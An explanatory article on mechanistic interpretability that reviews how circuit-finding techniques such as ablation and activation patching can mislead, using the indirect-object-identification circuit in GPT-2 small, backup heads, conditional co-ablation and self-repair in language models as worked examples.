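# When Circuit-Finding Techniques Mislead in Mechanistic Interpretability

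## Circuits and the techniques used to find them

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, in terms a person can follow, what computation the parts of a trained neural network carry out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this reverse engineering to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Much of the research involves looking for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, with the connections between them, that researchers claim produces one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. To find one, researchers remove parts, score them or swap their outputs, and see what happens to the model's answer.

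In a list of open problems for the field, Neel Nanda asked four questions about these techniques: when they are most useful, when they mislead, how to notice a misapplication, and which of them fail in the same way. His example was the backup head, a part of the model that takes over when a researcher disables another part with a similar function. If disabling a part ruins the model's performance, that is decent evidence that the part matters, but if performance doesn't change, a backup may have taken over. Nanda also advised researchers to keep track of which techniques fail in the same cases, because agreement between them is worth little there. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review with 29 authors including Nanda, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues write that the field's methods still need both conceptual and practical improvement.

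### One prompt on its way through the model

The usual test case is a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

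GPT-2 small reads this prompt as fourteen tokens, one for each of the thirteen words and one for the comma. At each token's position it carries a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, which starts as an embedding of the token and its position. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads to the stream, then the output of its MLP layer (a small feed-forward network). The stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the components have added so far and, as Elhage and colleagues stress, does no processing of its own. Later components take their input from this sum.

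Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the receiving position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's position, and it adds a transformed copy of the information there (the value) to the receiving position's stream. An MLP layer works on each position separately, so "Mary" can influence the prediction at the final "to" only if attention heads move information about the name there.

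At the last position, the model multiplies the final residual stream by an unembedding matrix, W_U, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating and normalising the logits turns them into probabilities. For the IOI task, researchers mostly measure the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 IOI sentences and gave the higher logit to the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

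The logit difference can reflect a component's contribution more consistently than the plain probability of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, imagine a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has occurred twice. This adds 1 to the logit difference regardless of what the rest of the model does, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. For example, raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty.

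### The circuit as a graph

Because every component adds its output to a shared sum, researchers can draw the model as a graph with components as nodes. An edge runs from one component to any later one whose input includes the first one's output, even when several layers lie between them. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model, so the nodes may be whole heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or a head at one particular token position.

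Wang and colleagues propose a circuit for IOI made up of 26 attention heads used at particular positions, or 1.1% of all head-position pairs. In the main part of the circuit, Duplicate Token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) bring that signal to the final "to", where it changes the queries of the Name Mover heads so that they attend less to "John". The Name Movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to into the output. The other heads in the circuit include two that make the right answer less likely and eight backups for the Name Movers.

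### Reading, removing and swapping

The cheapest technique changes nothing in the model. Direct logit attribution takes the vector h(x) that a head adds to the stream at the last position and computes its dot product with the direction that separates the two names:

contribution of the head = h(x) · (W_U[Mary] − W_U[John])

A positive number means that the head's output favours "Mary". A single forward pass (one ordinary run of the model) gives this number for every component. The numbers would add up to the logit difference if the model did not rescale the stream, a step called layer norm, just before unembedding. Wang and colleagues left the rescaling out of their dot products and report that attempts to approximate it gave similar results. The formula measures only a component's direct effect on the logits, so it misses any effect that a head has by changing another head's attention, as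 the S-Inhibition heads do.

Ablation removes a component's output and records the damage. The three common versions differ in what they put in its place.

- Zero ablation puts in zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, though, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies across those prompts and leaves whatever they share. Wang and colleagues took the average over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over real IOI sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice.
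- Resample ablation puts in the value that the component has on some other prompt, so that the replacement is at least one the model really produces.

Activation patching builds on the third idea with a carefully chosen pair of prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three forward passes:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, the one above, and save the activations.
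2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". Record the logit difference, still counted as "Mary" minus "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean value, and see how far the logit difference returns to its clean level.

They report the result as a fraction:

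patching effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean behaviour, and a score of 0 means it had no effect. If the clean difference were 3.5 and the corrupted difference were −3.5, a head whose patch brought the difference to 0 would score 0.5.

Denoising patches a clean activation into a corrupted run, and a strong result means that the clean activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising, also called resample ablation, patches a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the clean activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, the two are not symmetric, and neither result implies the other.

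Patching in either direction detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A head that registers only that a name should come next has much the same output on the clean and corrupted sentences, so swapping its output changes little. This helps isolate a mechanism, but the result holds only for the contrast the researcher chose. Replacing all the names with three unrelated ones would reveal heads that swapping "John" for "Mary" misses.

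Ordinary patching lets the changed activation affect everything downstream. Path patching restricts it to chosen connections. In the version of Wang and colleagues, the researcher picks a sending head and one or more receivers, say the queries of the Name Movers, and then

- saves all activations on the original prompt and on a second prompt with different names;
- runs the original prompt with the sender set to its value from the second prompt and every other head frozen at its original value, and records what the receivers would have computed;
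- runs the original prompt once more with only the receivers set to the recorded values, and lets everything after them recompute normally.

The change in logit difference comes from the connection between sender and receiver, since the frozen heads block every route through a third head, although MLP layers along the way still recompute. The S-Inhibition heads were found this way. Four heads, numbered 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 by layer and position in the layer, had a marked effect on the Name Movers' queries.

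Doing all this by hand is slow, so Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backward from the output to the input and tries replacing each edge's activation with its corrupted value. If the model's output distribution changes by less than a set threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the edge.

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*, also saves computation. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component, instead of patching the components one at a time. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), it needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together, whereas actual patching needs a separate run for each.

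### Testing a whole circuit

Components that each score highly may not work together as a circuit, so one has to run the circuit itself to find out. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), which deals with making the gradient estimates more accurate, cautions that even accurate effects for single components do not imply that the components reproduce the behaviour together.

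Wang and colleagues do so by mean-ablating every attention head outside the circuit. In what follows, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference that either achieves. C∖K is the circuit with a further set of heads K removed. Wang and colleagues set three criteria.

A circuit has high **faithfulness** if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the IOI circuit, this difference was 0.46 and F(M) was 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's score. Other researchers compute faithfulness differently, and the choice matters. For instance, the competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) measured faithfulness at many circuit sizes and took the area under the curve.

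A circuit has **completeness** if |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit, meaning that the circuit and the model still behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. If a model has two identical mechanisms in parallel, either of which is enough, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. But it is incomplete, because removing that mechanism from both makes the circuit fail while the model still works. Checking every K is impractical, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they tried random sets and whole classes of heads, but a greedy search for bad cases then found gaps as large as 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference.

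**Minimality** requires that for every head v in the circuit C, there is some set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. K is needed because removing a head has little effect while a duplicate of it remains. Every head in the IOI circuit met this criterion, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference. Many later circuits come with no claim of minimality, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers usually test only whether the collection they found is sufficient.

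Researchers can use the same intervention to explore or to confirm. To explore, a researcher patches one component at a time across the model, using prompts that differ in one narrow respect, and forms a hypothesis about which components are involved. To confirm a hypothesis, the researcher noises everything outside the proposed circuit at once, using prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles, and checks that the behaviour persists. Researchers can easily mistake an exploratory sweep for confirmation.

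Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 small's heads one by one on IOI prompts and counted a head as detected when its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. Using the pair of prompts above and logit difference as the measure, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition heads but only one of the three Name Movers. Every head they detected belonged to the published circuit, so the errors were all false negatives, meaning components that the model uses for the behaviour but the technique misses.

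Conversely, a false positive is a component that gets credit for a behaviour the model does not use it for. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how denoising can produce one. When the corrupted run strongly prefers "John", a patch that only damages the model and flattens its output will pull the logit difference up towards zero, which looks like a partial recovery of "Mary". Checking the two logits separately would expose the error. A real effect can also be misinterpreted. Knocking out the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small reverses the sign of the logit difference on IOI, but that layer strongly affects the model's output on any task, so the result is weak evidence that the layer has a specific role in identifying indirect objects.

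The two terms also apply to edges and to whole circuits, so a test that approves a wrong circuit gives a false positive. Measuring these error rates requires knowing the correct circuit. Conmy and colleagues used circuits that earlier researchers had mostly worked out by hand as the correct answers, so their error rates are only as reliable as those circuits.

### An intervention that works as intended

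The method works as hoped on the S-Inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues suspected that these four heads send the Name Movers two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for where that name first appeared in the sentence. To test this, they ran ordinary IOI prompts and replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. In the altered prompts, one or both signals pointed to the other name, or the name was unrelated. If the signals act independently, their effects should add. The last column of the table gives the values of the sum they fitted to the results, 2.31 for the position signal plus 0.99 for the name signal. An inverted signal is subtracted, and an unrelated name counts as zero.

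| Name signal | Position signal | Measured logit difference | Fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| unrelated name | original | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| inverted | original | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| original | inverted | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| unrelated name | inverted | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

With both signals inverted, GPT-2 small prefers "John" almost as strongly as it preferred "Mary" before. A separate ablation test inside the circuit fits the same account. Mean-ablating all four heads left a logit difference of 0.24, which is almost no preference between the names, and keeping any one of the four raised it to between 0.43 and 1.01. In the patching experiment, later components cannot have made up for much of the change, because the logit difference almost fully reversed.

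## Backup heads in the indirect-object task

Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Mover heads at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. These heads write the answer into the output, so one would expect removing them to do at least as much damage as removing the S-Inhibition heads, which left the IOI circuit with almost no preference between "Mary" and "John".

### The seven classes of head

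The table lists the circuit's heads roughly in the order in which information passes through them.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, and send a similar signal |
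| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signals to the final "to" and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until the Name Movers are gone |

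Induction heads normally continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head at the next A attends to B and raises its logit. It can find B because a Previous Token head has written information about A at B's position. In the IOI circuit, the Induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John", but later heads use its position rather than the word itself. Wang and colleagues did not work out how that happens.

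"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backward from the output, so it found the Name Movers first. For each head, it used path patching to replace the head's direct contribution to the final residual stream with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it. Few other heads had much direct effect.

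Wang and colleagues then examined the three helpful heads, which on average gave 0.59 of their attention to the indirect object's name. The more attention a head gave a name, the more strongly it wrote in the direction of that name's logit. To test whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

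Several kinds of measurement provide good evidence that these heads copy the answer, and the ablation result doesn't overturn it.

### What appeared when the Name Movers were gone

Wang and colleagues removed the Name Movers to check whether they had missed any copies. When they repeated the path patching without them, other heads now had a large direct effect on the answer. The two Negative Name Movers suppressed "Mary" less, and one of them, 10.7, began to favour it. Some S-Inhibition heads also contributed. From the remaining heads, they kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they called arbitrary, and named them Backup Name Movers. They suspected that the model had learned to tolerate missing parts because of dropout, the random disabling of units during training, but did not test this.

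The eight backup heads behave in different ways. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like Name Movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 favours "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. Removing the Name Movers can't change the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7, because every head in layer 9 reads the residual stream before any Name Mover has written to it. Only what later parts of the model do with those outputs can change.

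The minimality tests show the backup heads contributing inside the isolated circuit. Removing 9.6 after the other two Name Movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, so on that measurement alone, one of the three main heads looks harmful. Then removing 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1, 11.2 and 9.7 one by one lowered the logit difference to 0.81.

A faithfulness test would not have shown that these heads were missing. Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit that left out the backups, the Negative Name Movers and a few other heads. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's.

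The completeness test exposes the omission. Removing the Name Movers from both the model and the naive circuit leaves the model with a much higher logit difference than the circuit, because the model still has its backup heads. The test is easy to run, since it requires removing only one class of heads at a time.

Adding the backups did not make the circuit complete. The greedy search, which adds heads one at a time to a set to be removed, found gaps about as large for the 26-head circuit as for the naive one. One set it found consisted of two Name Movers, two Induction heads and a Previous Token head. Because the sets mix classes of heads, Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit still lacked.

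### Why both kinds of head look unimportant

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, zero-ablated the same heads separately and together. They used a single sentence pattern, on which GPT-2 small had a logit difference of 2.57. The table gives the drop in logit difference.

| Heads ablated | Sum of the drops when ablated one at a time | Drop when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
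| 3 Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. For random sets of eleven heads, the joint damage was close to the sum.

In the middle column alone, each Name Mover seems to matter little because other heads offset most of its loss. Each backup also seems to matter little, because the Name Movers are still there and the backup has little to add. The total for the eight backups is even slightly higher than the total for the three Name Movers. These measurements are accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude from a small drop that the model makes little use of the head.

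Comparing ablation with direct logit attribution would have given the researcher a warning. In the intact model, the three Name Movers contributed +2.52 to the logit difference, nearly equal to the total, yet removing them reduced it by only 0.28, so other components must have compensated. Gong and colleagues found that the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from +0.57 to +1.68. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the heads labelled as backups account for only about half of the compensation. Part of the remainder probably comes from the Negative Name Movers, given how they changed in the earlier experiment.

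### Scoring each head twice

Gong and colleagues propose a score, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), that measures how much more a head matters once a chosen set of heads is gone. Call the set S, here the three Name Movers, and let u be any other head. Let z₀ be the intact model's logits for the whole vocabulary, and z with a subscript the logits after ablating the heads named there. The effect of ablating u is then

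δ(u) = z₀ − z_{u}, with S in place

δ(u | S) = z_S − z_{S ∪ u}, with S already removed

and the score is the growth in the size of that effect:

score(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)]

The size E of a set of logit changes v is their variance across the vocabulary, with each token i weighted by the probability pᵢ that the intact model gives it:

E[v] = average over prompts of Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ

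Subtracting the mean discards any shift that all logits share, which wouldn't change the probabilities. The formula covers every token, so the researcher doesn't need to know the right answer. Many heads have large effects whether or not the Name Movers are present. Subtracting E[δ(u)] gives these heads a score of zero if their effect stays the same, while a backup head scores high.

The IOI task has 141 candidates, and each needs two ablated runs over the prompts. The whole calculation took about six seconds on one GPU.

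### A backup that leaves no trace

Is the second run really necessary, or could a better score find backups in the intact model? Gong and colleagues prove that for one class of scores there can be no substitute. The class consists of scores calculated from a component's own activation, the gradient of the output with respect to it, and the effect of ablating it alone. The proof is a small constructed model whose logits are

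z = z_base + [q + (1 − q)a_b] w

Here w is a direction in logit space, such as one favouring the right name. The number q is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are removed. The backup b has activation a_b, which is 1 normally and 0 after ablation. An irrelevant component n also has activation 1 but doesn't appear in the formula.

With the main heads present, q = 1 and the bracket equals 1 whatever a_b is. Ablating either b or n changes nothing. The gradient with respect to a_b is (1 − q)w = 0, and the gradient for n is also zero. The two components also have the same activation, so any score based only on activation, gradient and ablation effect must rank them equally.

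Removing the main heads sets q = 0. The bracket then equals a_b, so b supplies all of w and the output does not change. Ablating b as well removes w, while ablating n still has no effect. The conditional score is E[w] for b, which is positive, and 0 for n.

The proof shows that such a model can exist, but real backups need not be so hard to detect. The backup heads in GPT-2 small contribute a little even in the intact model. The proof also does not cover scores that use other information, such as where a head attends or whether it is active on the same prompts as the Name Movers, and these scores are quite informative.

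The second run makes it possible to calculate the total interaction between u and the heads in S, δ(u | S) − δ(u), without measuring each interaction individually. For a single removed head s, the interaction between u and s is the effect of ablating both minus the two separate effects. With three heads in S, seven interactions involve u: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. The joint effect of ablating S and u is the sum of all separate effects and interactions among the four heads. Subtracting the effect of ablating S alone cancels every term without u, and subtracting δ(u) then leaves the seven interactions. Their total doesn't reveal which of the removed heads u was backing up, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

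### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores rank the eight documented backups above the other 133 candidates. They report ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Score | Name Movers removed? | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
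| Ablating each head alone | No | 0.603 |
| AtP*, a refined form of attribution patching | No | 0.665 |
| Co-activation with the Name Movers | No | 0.93 |
| Attention to the indirect object's name | No | 0.96 |
| Ablation effect after removal, without subtraction | Yes | 0.758 |
| AtP*, change between the two states | Both states | 0.938 |
| CoAx | Both states | 0.941 |
| CoAx with a ratio in place of the subtraction | Both states | 0.984 |

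Gong and colleagues emphasise the difference between 0.941 and 0.665, the best result for an attribution score on the intact model. In the AtP* rows, the gradient estimate does almost as well when it also compares two states of the model, which suggests that the gain comes from that comparison.

Two simpler measurements on the intact model, attention and co-activation, do about as well as CoAx. Neither result contradicts the proof, because both measurements use information that the proof excludes. The attention score also requires knowing in advance what a Name Mover does. All eight backups are in layers 9 to 11, so a score can do well partly by favouring late layers. When Gong and colleagues restricted the candidates to those layers, attention fell to 0.79 and co-activation to 0.78, while CoAx still reached 0.91.

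Only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, so a ranking can have a high ROC-AUC and still place other heads alongside the backups near the top. The top eight heads by CoAx include four documented backups, and the top twenty include about six.

The labels also favour any score that removes the Name Movers, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups that way. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second reference set without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the indirect object's name and can copy names, but contribute little directly in the intact model. They found five, three of them documented backups. On this set, CoAx scored 0.983, while ablating heads one at a time scored 0.444, slightly worse than chance.

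Gong and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently damaging removal would bring out the backup heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the Name Movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. Using these sets as S gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, so the backups ranked a little below other heads. The choice of heads in S therefore matters, but S need not include every Name Mover. A single Name Mover gave 0.94, whereas adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the result to 0.74.

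### Do these heads carry the compensation?

Head 10.6 is a clear example of a backup head. From the final position, it gives 0.29 of its attention to the indirect object's name, as a Name Mover would, but its direct contribution in the intact model is only +0.07. Removing the Name Movers raises that contribution to +0.21, while that of a random comparison head stays near zero.

A head's larger contribution after the Name Movers are removed doesn't show that the model depends on the increase. To test for that dependence, Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers and froze sets of eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads could not respond to the removal. Freezing the documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that CoAx ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, and freezing random sets lowered it by 0.27 on average, with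 wide variation.

The documented backups therefore provide part of the compensation. But the test can't show which heads are backups. Freezing the eight heads chosen by co-activation caused a drop of 1.97, and freezing the eight chosen by AtP* caused a drop of 1.36, even though AtP* chose no documented backups. Freezing a Negative Name Mover, for instance, would do damage because the head would continue to suppress "Mary" at full strength.

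Gong and colleagues also tested whether adding heads to a circuit without backups would make it respond to the loss of the Name Movers as the full model does. They measured how much the logit difference dropped in the circuit and in the full model, and took the gap between the two drops as the circuit's incompleteness. This applies the completeness test to only one subset K, the three Name Movers. The gap was 0.47 before any heads were added. Adding the top eight heads by CoAx reduced it to 0.24, below the documented circuit's 0.30, while adding random heads gave a gap of 0.50.

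Choosing heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it, did even better, at 0.18, but included only one documented backup. So a circuit can evidently match the size of the model's response using the wrong heads.

Another test removed the chosen heads along with the Name Movers and compared the result with removing the documented backups instead. Gong and colleagues call CoAx's match close, which seems generous for the logit difference, since it was off by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads. CoAx matched the full output distribution considerably better than random heads did.

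### Where the method can be used

The analyst has to supply S for CoAx. The method can find what backs up a component the analyst already suspects, but a researcher who dismissed the Name Movers after ablating them one by one would have no reason to include them in S. Direct logit attribution or path patching could suggest candidates for S, since both identified the Name Movers before anyone ablated them.

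Labelled backups exist only for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, so all the recovery figures come from one behaviour in one small model. Gong and colleagues tried other sets of heads in the circuit and compared CoAx with the loss from freezing each candidate. The two rankings agreed in 11 of 12 cases, but weakly, with an average correlation of 0.12.

They also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, with up to 8 billion parameters, on repeated sequences of random tokens. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by CoAx. Removing these ten did more damage than removing ten random heads in every model, and 6.70 times as much when averaged over model families. The same ratio for AtP*, which uses only the intact model, was 6.86, so the second run gave no advantage on average in this test.

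## Why language models appear to repair themselves

GPT-2 small, the model with the backup heads, was trained with dropout. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in a much larger language model trained without it, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. Compensation is therefore not unique to GPT-2 small, and dropout can't be a necessary cause, though it may still encourage compensation in other models.

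McGrath and colleagues gave a language model factual prompts and ablated a whole attention layer by replacing its output with its output on another prompt from the same set. They compared the layer's direct effect on the answer's logit with the change in that logit after the ablation. The two would match if the contributions of later layers stayed the same. Often the ablation lowered the logit less than the direct effect implied, because those contributions had also changed.

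Some of the compensation came from late MLP layers, which behave differently from a backup head. In the intact model, they lower the logit of the top-ranked token. When an ablation removes support for that token, they lower its logit less.

A small drop after an ablation has two possible explanations. A later component may have started doing something it doesn't normally do, as the word "backup" suggests. Or it may always have opposed the ablated component, and now has less to oppose. The difference matters for finding circuits because a component that always opposes the answer belongs in an account of the intact model, while one that becomes active only after damage matters mainly for interpreting ablations.

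### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one head at a time on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter open model, they used a million tokens from its training data. Using resample ablation with values from unrelated text, they measured

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on it. For example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and the ablation reduces this to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative result for a head that was helping means that later components did worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

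Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes. The repair was imperfect, since ablating these heads usually still lowered the correct logit slightly on average. It was also noisy. For the same head, changes later in the model restored almost nothing on some tokens and left the correct logit higher than before the ablation on others. Because of this noise, Rushing and Nanda give no overall percentage, and they doubt that self-repair has a single clear mechanism.

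Self-repair probably doesn't stop researchers from finding the most important heads in a circuit. A few components matter far more than the rest, so a head can lose much of its measured effect to self-repair and still stand out. Researchers are more likely to miss heads with borderline effects, and to miss heads on narrow tasks where the repair may be complete.

### Repair by rescaling

Even heads in the last layer of the Pythia models showed self-repair. In these models attention and MLP run side by side within a layer, so no other component comes after those heads. That leaves the final layer norm, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to the stream's length. If S′ is the factor after the ablation, then for such a head

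Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

A head that supports the correct token tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing its output therefore tends to reduce the stream's norm, and dividing by the smaller S′ makes all the remaining contributions larger.

A small change in S can offset much of the head's lost direct effect. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rescaling has made up for 0.29 of the lost 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

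Rushing and Nanda measured how the normalisation scaling factor changed when they ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The factor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. They suggest either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the scaling factor during the ablation.

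Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation restored around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, and they treat the result as a rough indication. They also write that normalisation explains up to around 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If later changes restore 50% of a head's direct effect, and normalisation alone restores 30%, then normalisation accounts for 60% of the repair.

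### Removing what a suppressor acts on

Rushing and Nanda also found a mechanism they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Zero-ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x although the head's direct effect was x. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.7x, which comes entirely from the neuron no longer subtracting.

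In the last MLP layer, a few neurons often provided much of this effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The helpful neurons varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions. Rushing and Nanda don't report the total share of the repair that comes from anti-erasure.

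Attention heads can do the same thing. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit. On the prompt about Mary and John, it works like this:

1. The Name Movers write in favour of "Mary" at the final "to".
2. Head 10.7 computes its query from a stream that now favours "Mary". This query matches the key at the earlier "Mary", so the head attends there.
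3. The head lowers the logit of the token it attends to, in this case "Mary".

Removing the Name Movers disrupts step 2. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the Name Movers' contribution to the suppressor's input with a baseline, the suppressor attended about equally to the two names instead of singling out "Mary". So ablating the Name Movers removes their support for the answer and also much of the suppression of it.

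This explains why the Negative Name Movers seem to help after the ablation, but not why a head such as 10.6 begins to write more strongly in favour of "Mary". A suppressor can also provide only limited repair by suppressing less, since its suppression can't fall below zero.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the repair comes from this source. They zero-ablated retrieval heads, their name for a group that includes heads like the Name Movers, and split the result as follows:

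H = D − R − B − N

H is the fall in the logit difference, and D is the direct contribution lost with the ablated heads. R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker copy suppression (R) contributed 0.32 logits of this, and other heads and MLPs (B) contributed 0.51.

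The balance varies even within one model family. The table shows how B divides between attention heads and MLPs in three of the six Pythia models tested, after ablations calibrated to remove about 0.8 logits.

| Model | Lost contribution (D) | Weaker suppression (R) | Other heads | MLPs | Normalisation (N) | Fall in logit difference (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
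| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

In the 410M model, most of the repair came from weaker suppression. In the 1B model, it came from other heads, and a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response. Both models did slightly better at the task after the ablation. The 12B model recovered only about a third of its loss, so ablating these heads would be less misleading there.

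Gupta and colleagues counted only two copy-suppression heads per model in this comparison. Any other suppressors would fall under "other heads", so the 1B result doesn't prove that backup heads accounted for all of the repair.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. They claim that the components that seem to compensate already respond to the ablated component in the intact model, and that ablation merely exposes this. A single ablation can't show whether a later component has switched on or has responded in proportion to a change in its input, so they changed the upstream signal in steps.

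Their method needs pairs of prompts with opposite answers. Let a(x) be the activation of an important neuron on one prompt, and a(x′) its activation on the partner prompt. The midpoint and the contrast are

m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2

Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

and forcing the activation to any value v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its original value, and at λ = −1 it takes the value it has on the partner prompt. At λ = 0 its value is the midpoint of those two, so it is the same for both prompts. When λ is above 1 or below −1, the neuron's value falls outside the range between the two original values.

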